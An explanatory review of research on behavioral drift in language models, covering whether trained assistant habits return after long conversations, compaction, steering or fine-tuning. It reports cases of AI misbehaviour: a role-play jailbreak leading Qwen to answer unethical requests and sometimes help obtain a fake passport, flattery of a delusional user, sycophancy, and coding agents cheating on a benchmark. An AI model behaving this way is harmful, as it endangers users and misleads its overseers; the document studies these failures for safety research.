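# Do trained dispositions pull perturbed language models back? Evidence on reversion, and whether it limits drift

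## What can be disturbed in a language model, and what it could return to

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, which gives it fairly steady habits, such as answering politely, declining some requests and pointing out mistakes. A long conversation can erode these habits, more training can overwrite them, and researchers sometimes disturb the model's internal computation to see what happens. In some of these cases the old behavior comes back. Researchers have called this reversion, recovery, rebound and elasticity, but it has quite different causes in different cases.

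The causes of reversion matter because of drift, a change in behavior away from a stated reference point that builds up or persists during use. If something in a trained model pulls its behavior back, drift might stay small without much supervision. But if the model only seems to be pulled back because someone opened a new chat, systems that carry the old chat forward won't have that protection.

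### Where a change can sit

A model's behavior is the probability $p_\theta(y \mid c)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ given context $c$. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, learned in training. The context is all the text the model sees when it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, it includes the operator's standing instructions, every message, the definitions and results of any tools, and the output in progress. Anything that changes the behavior has to change $c$, change $\theta$, or interfere with the computation that produces $y$ from them.

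The model's activations are the intermediate numbers in that computation. The weights and the context determine them, so they are a separate source of change only when an experimenter adds something to them, such as random noise or a fixed signal that pushes the output toward a certain tone (steering). The push ends when the experimenter stops, but some of its effects remain. Text that the model wrote under the push stays in the context, and servers store past activations in a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing earlier text at each step. These caches usually preserve information only for the current session, according to *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026).

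Changes in the context last as long as the conversation. They can also reinforce themselves, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. For example, a flattering answer at message ten is part of the text from which the model predicts its answer at message twelve. Behavior can therefore drift without any change in the weights. Anthropic describes its Messages API, the interface through which other programs call its models, as stateless by default. This means it keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so the calling program sends the whole history each time. That history can include assistant messages the model never wrote, which lets a researcher give a model an invented conversation history. When a conversation outgrows the available space, the software may use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. The earlier text can then influence the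 next answer only through that summary.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, stress that this passing state does not become long-term memory unless something writes it down. Many agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, keep notes or files that they read again in later sessions. This persistent memory reaches the model only when software loads it into the context, so formally it belongs to $c$, but unlike the passing state, it remains after the session closes. Some agents also have a file that describes their own character. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, counts this self-description as a separate layer between post-training and memory, because an agent may be able to edit it.

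Changes to a model's weights last longest. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and its effects stay until someone trains the model again or restores a saved copy. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, so the model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Removing the add-on restores the original model. No such training happens during ordinary use. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), developers fix the weights of today's agents at deployment and rarely or never update them, because training is costly, new learning risks erasing old, and each update needs a fresh safety evaluation.

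Tallam writes that, unlike editing an instruction, "a change to weights alters the interpreter of the instruction." Tallam also gives each layer a rough score for reversibility: 0.95 for the self-description, 0.35 for memory and 0.10 for weights. These scores are illustrative guesses, and the one for weights looks too low for a developer who has a saved copy of the earlier weights, since loading it undoes every change at once. That score better fits the harder task of removing one unwanted effect of training while keeping the rest.

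### Two starting points

A deployed assistant has two earlier states that could be called its original behavior, because developers build it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights on a very large body of text to lower the average of $-\log p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Predicting text well requires predicting the people in it, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a model that can simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and other AI systems. In the second, much smaller stage, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and training against harmful ones. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one of the characters that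 pretraining made available, the Assistant persona, though they are unsure how complete their account is.

Drift therefore has to be defined relative to a named reference point, either the post-trained assistant or the pretrained model. The two behave in opposite ways on much of what people care about. For example, the assistant declines a request for help with something dangerous, while the pretrained model continues the text as a document containing that request might, which sometimes means giving the instructions. In such cases, a model that moves back toward its pretraining moves away from its safety training, so a report of "reversion" could be good or bad news if it doesn't say which one the model moved toward.

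The assistant's knowledge, grammar and much of its manner come from pretraining, so a return to the pretrained model would leave most of that alone. Post-trained behavior is not always good. If the people who rated answers during post-training liked hearing that they were right, the training will have instilled some flattery along with the politeness, and a model that returns to its trained behavior will return to the flattery too.

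Flattery makes a convenient running example. Suppose a writer shows an assistant a novel in progress, one chapter after another, all in the same chat. In a fresh chat the assistant would give unreserved praise with probability 0.2 and a mixed verdict with probability 0.8. By message sixty, after a good deal of fishing for compliments, the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. One common way to put a single number on such a gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

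$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere. If $q$ is the flattering assistant's distribution and $p$ is the fresh one's, it is $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 \ln(0.3/0.8)$, or about 0.58. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 0.53, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

The choice of $p$ matters much more. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measures drift in conversation by KL divergence, but its $p$ is the output of GPT-4.1, a different and stronger model that stands in for behavior true to the user's goal. The divergence therefore measures how far the tested model is from GPT-4.1 at each point in the conversation. It could stay flat while the tested model moved far from its own trained habits, if GPT-4.1's answers to the same conversation moved with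 it.

### Four kinds of return

Suppose now that the writer's assistant becomes candid again. This could happen in four ways, and the evidential value of each is different.

The writer might close the chat, open a new one and paste in the next chapter. Unreserved praise is then back at 0.2. This is a reset, meaning the behavior returned because the cause of the change is gone, not because anything pulled it back. The context is what it was at the start and the weights never moved, so the model gives the same probabilities. Switching off a steering signal, deleting a memory file and removing a LoRA add-on are also resets. A reset in the chat shows that the weights did not change, but it doesn't show whether the assistant's praise would have fallen back at message eighty if the writer had stayed in the old chat.

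Spontaneous recovery would be a return to the trained behavior while the cause of the drift is still present. The sixty messages are still in the context, the writer is still angling for praise, and nobody has complained, but the model's verdicts become mixed again. Something other than the input must then be pushing the model back, most likely its post-training. Of the four kinds of return, only this one would show a pull toward the trained assistant, so apparent cases need the most scrutiny. The writer may have changed the subject or stopped fishing for praise, in which case the cause went away and the return was a reset. Compaction may have dropped the most flattering exchanges. And if someone noticed the flattery because it was at its worst, the next reading of a noisy measure will usually be lower even without a pull.

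In assisted recovery, someone intervenes. The writer types a reminder to be honest, an engineer adds a steering signal, or a developer runs corrective training. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique called activation capping, which finds a direction in the activations that tracks how assistant-like the model's current character is, and holds the activations along it within their normal range. A return after such help shows that the old behavior is easy to restore, at least when the help is small compared with the training that first produced the behavior. Measuring how easily and how completely it returns requires a comparison with the fresh chat. If the rate of unreserved praise is 0.2 in the fresh chat, and a reminder lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4, the assistant has gone three fifths of the way back. A reminder can also overshoot, since a model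 that follows instructions will turn harsh when told to, whatever its earlier habits.

The terminology can mislead. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) uses "ordinary reset" for a message that asks the model to ignore earlier text that stays in the context. That is an assisted recovery, since a reset would delete the text. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), reversion is a fault, because the operator wants the agent to depart from its trained default by keeping an assigned name and character, and the agent falls back to identifying as the underlying assistant.

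Elasticity concerns the weights. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a tendency of post-trained models to revert toward the distribution they learned in pretraining when someone fine-tunes them further. In the novelist's case, the developer might read the chats and remove the flattery by fine-tuning the assistant on a few thousand examples of candid criticism. Some months later, the developer might fine-tune the same model on something unrelated, such as formatting invoices. If the model is elastic, it becomes less candid again, and other behaviors from post-training, including refusals, may weaken too. This pull would limit how far the model can get from its pretrained state, but it would do so by moving the model away from the assistant its developers released.

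### When drift would limit itself

Let $D_t$ be the distance from a named reference point after $t$ steps of use, whether the steps are messages, sessions or rounds of training. Drift is self-limiting if $D_t$ stays below some bound $B$ without outside correction, however long the deployment lasts. The share of flattering answers, for example, can never exceed 100 percent, so drift in that share is always bounded, and $B$ is useful only if it is well below the level at which the behavior does harm. A flat curve over twenty messages supports a claim about two thousand only if there is also some reason to expect the curve to stay flat.

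Self-limiting drift does not require any return either. The writer's assistant might settle at 0.7 and stay there, which would be bounded but still bad. Nor does return guarantee that drift is limited. An assistant could recover after each bout of flattery, but a little less each time, so that the level it returns to gradually rises.

The question is then whether any of the four returns usefully limits drift, and in which deployments. The easiest case is stateless deployment, where every session starts from the same weights with nothing carried over. Drift there cannot exceed what one session can produce, but that limit comes from the design of the service, since someone or something has to end the session. A limit that comes from the model itself would have to show up within a single session that runs for days, with no reset, where only spontaneous recovery could hold the behavior in place.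 The reset is weaker for agents that keep a memory, because a new session opens with the old notes. Assisted recovery still works for them, but only as often as somebody notices the need for it. If the weights keep changing after release, even an empty context no longer brings back the assistant that the developer tested. Elasticity would be the natural candidate for a pull in that setting, and it would pull toward the pretrained model.

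## Drift within one conversation: does it level off or keep growing?

Within one conversation, the weights stay fixed while the context grows, so any limit on drift has to come from how the model responds to its own growing history. Dongre and colleagues argue that there is such a limit. In their experiments, the gap between a model's output and the output that the user's goal called for stayed roughly level from turn to turn, rather than compounding as many people expect. They describe this with a recurrence, an equation that calculates the drift at each turn from the drift at the previous one.

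### The recurrence, and a worked case

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

$D_t$ is the drift at turn $t$. The function $g$ is how much drift tends to rise or fall from its current level, and Dongre and colleagues attribute this change to the model's imperfect memory of the conversation. The noise $\eta_t$ comes from random sampling and small differences in wording, and it never exceeds a fixed size. The last term, $\delta_t$, is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the user's goal, and is zero when nobody intervenes. Without corrections, drift tends to settle at a level $D^*$ if $g$ is positive below that level and negative above it.

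Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conversation pushes the model away by 0.1 a turn and something pulls it back by 0.2 of its current drift, so drift changes by $g(D) = 0.1 - 0.2D$ each turn. Starting from zero and ignoring noise, drift goes to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and approaches 0.5, where push and pull cancel. The remaining distance shrinks by a fifth each turn, so drift covers half of it in about 3 turns. With a correction of 0.05 a turn, drift levels off at 0.25 instead. With no pull, drift grows by 0.1 a turn without limit and reaches 200 by turn 2,000.

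A very weak pull is hard to distinguish from no pull. If the pull is 0.01 of the current drift, drift eventually levels off at 10, but at turn eight it is 0.77, compared with 0.80 with no pull. An eight-turn experiment with any noise would miss the difference.

A bigger problem is that drift can level off even when nothing pulls it back. Suppose there is no pull, and the push starts at 0.1 but fades by a fifth each turn, perhaps because the novelist is running out of new ways to seek praise. Drift is then $0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + \dots$, which adds up to $0.5(1 - 0.8^t)$ after $t$ turns, the same curve as before.

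The two cases produce different drift only when the pressure changes. Suppose the writer stops fishing at message thirty but leaves the earlier exchanges in the chat. With a pull of 0.2, drift loses a fifth of its value every turn and is close to zero fifteen turns later. Without a pull, it stays near 0.5 for the rest of the chat. The informative evidence is therefore how a model behaves after the pressure stops, or after a sudden jolt, while the old text is still in its context.

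Dongre and colleagues also derive a bound, in which the distance to $D^*$ shrinks by a constant factor every turn until only noise remains. But they assume this shrinking, which is equivalent to assuming a pull toward $D^*$. Their requirement that $g$ be monotone doesn't guarantee it, since $g(D) = 0.1D$ is monotone and makes drift grow exponentially. They call the result "illustrative rather than universal", which seems right, so the argument depends on the experiments.

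The equation also doesn't show where a pull comes from, because it can describe either a model that recovers by itself or one that somebody keeps correcting. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a continuous-time version of the linear case, $dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$, where $\alpha$ is the push, $\gamma$ the pull and $\sigma\,dW$ random jitter. Average drift settles at $\alpha/\gamma$ with variance $\sigma^2/2\gamma$, so a stronger pull lowers the level and narrows the swings around it. In that paper, the pull comes from a contract, a set of requirements that software enforces on the agent from outside.

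### What the turn-by-turn measurements show

Dongre and colleagues ran two experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B, all open-weight models from 2024. In a rewriting task, the model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit. Each new turn included a request that conflicted with those rules, such as adding a personal anecdote, and the requests grew more insistent over eight turns. In the runs with reminders, the researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6. The other experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service dialogues about shopping and flights. The tested model played the customer, with a fixed goal and personality, and the reminders came at turns 4 and 7.

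In both, drift was measured as the KL divergence from GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. In the customer simulations, this divergence stayed within a narrow band from early to late turns and sometimes fell slightly.

| Model | Customer simulation: average KL, without and with reminders | Rewriting task: estimated settling level, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
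| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 → 5.4 | 20.4 → 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 → 6.1 | 14.8 → 15.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.8 → 6.4 | no estimate |
| GPT-4.1, the reference model | not tested | 1.8 → 0.6 |

Reminders lowered the average divergence in the customer simulations by 6 to 12 percent. They had a larger effect on ratings from a judge model, which scored how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and character on a five-point scale. Those ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. In some runs, drift resumed after the reminder. In the rewriting task, the estimated level for Llama 70B was higher with reminders. Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift and don't discuss this exception.

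Much of a level like 15 is probably a standing difference between the two models rather than something that built up in conversation, because a different model already words things differently from GPT-4.1 on the first turn.

To show that a restoring force was at work, the researchers fitted a line to the change in drift against its current level, $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$. A negative slope $b$ means that drift tends to fall after it has been high, and the level where it stops changing is $-a/b$. Every slope was negative, but pure noise would also produce a negative slope. If $D_t$ varies randomly around a constant, independently from turn to turn, a high reading is usually followed by a lower one, and the expected slope is $-1$. The line would also explain half of the variance in the changes, because each change is the difference between two independent readings and the line accounts for one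 of them.

The fit for Llama 70B without reminders has a slope of $-1.05$ and explains 49 percent of the variance. The fit for GPT-4.1 measured against itself, where there should be almost no drift to recover from, has a slope of $-0.96$ and also explains 49 percent. For Llama 8B with reminders, the slope is $-2.44$, which taken literally would mean that the swings get wider each turn.

These experiments are evidence against runaway growth, at least over about eight turns and when drift is measured as distance from GPT-4.1. They don't show a pull toward trained behavior. The fits look more as if each turn's input sets the level of drift anew.

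### Other reasons for a plateau

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why repeating a claim to a language model has less and less effect. They gave models a question followed by an assertion of an answer, repeated up to 1,000 times in one prompt. A language model reads its context through attention, which takes a weighted average over the earlier text. When that text is one sentence repeated, each further copy changes the average less. Hu and colleagues prove that, for an idealized model with unlimited context, the internal state at the point of answering converges to a fixed limit.

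That limit can favor either answer. Some answers switched to the asserted one almost at once, some switched late, and some never did, however long the repetition went on. In six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers' estimate of the limit correctly predicted whether the answer would change in roughly 80 to 86 percent of cases. The proof doesn't involve trained behavior, and the model may well level off at the wrong answer. If the novelist asks "isn't it wonderful?" sixty times, the flattery should level off because of this limit alone. But real conversations usually bring in new material, which the proof doesn't cover.

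Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested what happens when the material is new. They recorded a model's position on a question, filled its context with some activity, and asked again. A "belief" here is only the model's stated choice between two opposing statements. The activities included ten rounds of debate with another model, ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, and reading up to 80,000 words of political writing. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and by 72.7% after persuasion that relied on factual information. Claude Sonnet 4's shifted by 24.9% and 27.2%. The shifts may be this large partly because the researchers picked safety queries that one model accepted and another refused.

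They also measured behavior by giving the model a task in which each available tool or action implied a stance, such as booking a vegan restaurant. GPT-5's behavior shifted by 40.6% after debate. When the researchers varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, stated beliefs shifted early and then stabilized, while behavior kept shifting as the conversation got longer. Someone who only asked the model for its opinion would have seen a plateau and might have concluded that the drift had stopped.

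The reading experiments show how drift can level off when a model's answers have little room left to move. Longer exposure to conservative books kept shifting the models' answers, whereas progressive books shifted them early or not at all. The models leaned progressive on the survey questions to begin with, which Geng and colleagues give as the likely reason the conservative shifts were larger. When they blanked out the sentences most relevant to a survey question, the shifts did not consistently shrink, which suggests that the text's overall framing caused them.

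Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after each activity, and they leave open whether the shifts would fade. Their experiments therefore can't show a pull back toward the original answers, but they show that nothing in GPT-5 kept its answers from shifting over ten rounds.

Drift in sessions with actual users has a similar shape early on. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions of a voice assistant for older adults and counted a turn as drift if the assistant departed from its function, its boundaries or the session's procedure. About one in ten assistant turns drifted. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle of the conversation. In the physical wellness sessions, it rose from 3 percent of turns in the first tenth to 38 percent about two thirds of the way through. The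 decline after the peak could mean that the assistant recovered, but the last minutes of a care session may just leave less room for drift.

### Position on the Assistant Axis

None of these measurements compares the model's internal state with that of the trained assistant. Lu and colleagues built one that does. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to each play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester and ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average over the roles the model fully adopted. A model's position at any moment is the projection of its activations onto that direction, and high values mean that its internal state resembles the default assistant's.

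The axis doesn't seem to be an artifact of the subtraction. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, gave nearly the same leading direction in all three models. That direction was close to the axis, and the default assistant sat at one extreme of it. When the researchers steered pretrained models along the axis, completions more often described helpful human jobs such as therapist or consultant. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training refines a character learned in pretraining.

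Lu and colleagues tracked how models' positions changed in coding, writing, therapy-like and philosophical conversations, with three other models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long. The tested models drifted slightly during coding and writing but stayed within the assistant's range. They moved well away from that range when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. Fifteen turns is short for coding work, but *ContextEcho* (2026) measured a coding session of 9,643 agent steps and found substantial drift in some models, which compaction did not reliably undo.

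Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said. They turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The messages explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In the recurrence, this would mean that almost nothing carries over from one turn to the next, which agrees with the noise-like slopes in Dongre and colleagues' data.

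That conclusion calls for caution because each user message depends on the model's earlier replies, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Drift could therefore accumulate through the exchange even if earlier drift doesn't directly affect the model's next reply. For example, a lonely user may answer a warm reply with a more intimate message, which moves the model further. A cleaner test would send the same final message after a short history and after a long one.

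The other reason is their second experiment. The first turn assigned the model a role and asked a harmless question, and the second turn asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Some of what came earlier evidently matters, although the role instruction was still in context during the second turn.

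Activation capping, their remedy, puts a floor under the position. At selected layers, the successive stages of the model's computation, it replaces the activations $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position and $\tau$ is the floor. If the floor is 2 and the position is 0.5, the minimum is $-1.5$, so the formula adds 1.5 units along the axis and brings the position up to 2. If the position is 3, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set the floor at about the typical position of a default assistant reply, and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play, by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of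 instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not suffer.

They also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, whose family was worried, that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. The replay reused the original user messages, so we can't tell how the user would have responded to the better replies. Capping is a form of assisted recovery that is applied continuously and needs access to the model's internals. The results show that the assistant's behavior is still available deep into a bad conversation, but not that the model would return to it unaided.

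One of their conversations comes close to the test that the worked case calls for. The opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider tips, and its position on the axis dropped as it answered unethical requests in character. Then the user asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, its position returned to the assistant's range, with the jailbreak still in the context. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier requests of that kind.

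Lu and colleagues take Qwen's return as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". But this is one conversation, and they had found that practical how-to questions are among the messages that keep models near the assistant persona, so the questions may have pushed Qwen back without any pull from its training. A fair test would follow the jailbreak with messages that push the model neither toward the assistant nor away from it. However, the harmful instruction was still in the context when Qwen returned, so a cleared context doesn't explain the return.

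*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues instead that while the context remains, corrections can slow drift but cannot reverse it, because the model still bases each new reply partly on the uncorrected text. The claim that corrections cannot reverse drift looks wrong, given the Qwen conversation and the lower divergences after reminders. But old text may keep some influence after the behavior has apparently recovered, which would fit the half of the reruns in which Qwen still helped with the passport.

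There is more evidence that models return to the default assistant when an instruction's influence weakens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models strayed from their instructions within as few as eight rounds, or forgot rules the user had set and went back to their default way of responding. The usual explanation is attention decay, in which an instruction at the start gets a shrinking share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. This is drift relative to the assigned role, but a return relative to the post-trained assistant. It offers the novelist little reassurance, because the pressure toward flattery comes from the latest messages, and attention decay would weaken an opening request for honesty first.

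### Settling somewhere other than the assistant

In most of these conversations, a human or simulated user kept making new requests. Two copies of a model talking to each other with no task also settle, often far from the assistant persona. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state or region that nearby paths move into and then stay in. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They represented each reply as a point, with replies of similar content and style close together, and subtracted the effect of the topic.

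When copies of one model debated each other, the debates of different models started in a common region and separated over the turns, until each model's final replies occupied their own region. For all eight models scored, the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of the model's own replies. The same pattern appeared when the two copies held a discussion without assigned sides, and when some debates were repeated with different random seeds. Models without an assigned side also leveled off at different opinions rather than becoming steadily more extreme.

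These regions are reproducible endpoints, but the case for calling them attractors is incomplete because nobody perturbed a conversation to see whether it returned. The closest test paired different models and showed that the endpoint depends on the partner. On average, the two models' final replies were 24 percent closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way toward its partners' regions, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds. Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does, so drift can spread from one model to another.

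The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with almost no vocabulary. One proposed mechanism is that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tone, and these additions compound. If so, the push toward further drift would grow as the conversation drifted, and would stop growing only when there was nothing left to intensify.

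In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of the same model, using six models from different companies. Several of the models converged on the bliss state, so it isn't limited to one company's models. Drift in these conversations leveled off without anyone correcting it, but in a state that no developer would choose as an assistant's default.

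Dialogue made the models' later answers to test questions safer, and conversations that reached the bliss state produced the most aligned answers overall. Lu and colleagues had found that models answer harmfully more often the further they are from the assistant persona, and that strong steering away from it often brings out a mystical, theatrical style. Both results can be true, because distance from the assistant doesn't determine which character has replaced it. In Lu and colleagues' data, a model playing an angel and a model playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

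## What a new conversation, a summary or a reminder restores

The surest way to undo drift within a conversation is to start a new one. If the weights stay fixed and nothing carries over, the reset is necessarily complete, however long the conversation was. This is true whether the model has a strong pull toward its trained behavior, no pull, or runaway drift, so a successful reset doesn't show which of these is the case.

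A new chat can limit drift even in a model with no pull. In the worked case, which uses invented numbers, a push of 0.1 a turn brings such a model's drift to 0.5 at turn five. With a pull of 0.2, drift under the same push levels off near 0.5 however long the chat goes on. Ending every chat after five turns therefore gives a model with no pull the same bound.

The bound holds only if the new chat starts without the old context. If the writer pastes in the assistant's earlier praise along with the next chapter, part of what caused the drift comes back. An agent that keeps notes does something similar without being asked. *ContextEcho* also warns that a provider can replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, so a new chat may open with a different model.

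### Microsoft's limit on Bing chats

An early example of such a limit dates from February 2023, when Bing had just opened a chat mode to testers. Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes replied in the user's tone. Both causes lie in the accumulated context, and the company was considering a tool that would let users refresh the context or start over.

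Soon afterwards, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and a broom icon beside the search box cleared the context. Microsoft said the context had to be cleared "so the model won't get confused". It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

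The cap forced a reset at a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Microsoft didn't publish any measurements of Bing's tone before and after the cap, so the episode shows how a company can limit drift through the design of a service, but not how well this worked. Microsoft soon raised the cap to six turns and added a turn counter. By June 2023 the limit was 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). That limit let chats run past the length at which the trouble had started.

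### What a summary leaves out

A short cap on session length doesn't suit an agent that works for hours on one task, because a new session would discard its understanding of the work along with the drift. Such agents usually rely on compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which the model writes the summary when its context is 90 to 95 percent full. The effect on drift depends on what the summary leaves out.

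The researchers gave agents tasks from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without its source code. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The software discarded that message at the first compaction, so the rules stayed in the context only if the summary restated them. The prompt for the summary included a request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

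The loss builds up because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a rule that has dropped out. If every summary lost 31 percent of the remaining rules, as the first one did, fewer than 0.1 of the three rules would be left on average after ten summaries, but the agents still had about one. Differences between the models probably explain the slower loss. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51, so the average at the tenth summary mixes agents that lost every rule early with agents that kept almost all of them.

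Summaries of real sessions lose less, but they lose the same kind of information. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of exchanges between programmers and coding agents, and used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent according to one judge model, or about 75 percent according to another. It dropped 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that the model keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without instructions about how to behave.

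If the novelist opened the chat by asking for honest criticism, a summary that drops this instruction returns the assistant to its trained default for how critical to be, which may be more flattering than what the writer asked for. Flattery from earlier in the chat could also survive, because the model writes the summary with all sixty messages in view and might include a line such as "the opening chapters are outstanding" as an established fact. Salle and colleagues didn't test for this. They did check whether losing the rules led to cheating, and found that agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

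### Measuring manner in long coding sessions

The October 2026 version of *ContextEcho* directly tests whether compaction brings back a model's manner. It uses 57 sessions that 29 people donated from their own work with Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. At chosen points, the researchers copied the session, added a question to the copy, recorded the model's answer and discarded the copy. The session itself never contained the question, so one measurement couldn't affect the next.

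The 25 questions are unrelated to the task. The main results use five that ask about the model as a programmer, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A judge model, which couldn't see what came before the question, scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 3 means the model hedged in a way the researchers associate with a trained assistant, for example by saying it has no personal preferences before describing what various languages are good for. A 0 means an unhedged first-person claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 deep into one session when it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

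Any very long context might change a model's answers, regardless of its content. The researchers therefore asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the session. For a model $M$ at step $t$, the drift gap over a set of questions $P$ is

$$\Delta(t, M) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \bar J^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar J^{\,\text{session}}_{t,p} \right]$$

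where $\bar J$ is the average score for a question. A positive gap means that the model sounded less like an assistant after the real session than after the filler. As a further check, the researchers asked factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?", and for 21 of 22 models the gap was exactly zero. Real sessions changed how models talked about themselves without making them worse at simple questions.

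In one experiment, 23 models from ten organizations answered the questions at 12 points along a single session of 9,643 steps. For 17 of them, the average gap was at least 0.30. Among the 22 models with readings at all 12 points, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's small Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. The remaining model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had a gap of +1.00, but from only one point.

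All 23 models read the same transcript, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 working in Claude Code. For most of them, the gap therefore measures how readily they adopt the style of another model's text. A deployed agent reads its own earlier replies, and the researchers haven't tested whether all these models drift as much when they do that.

The researchers also measured reply length, which didn't need a judge. They asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. In each of three sessions, the median reply was 1.5 to 10 times as long as after filler text. When the request specified the exact output, such as a one-word answer or a particular line of code, the session made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

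### Early drift that compaction leaves in place

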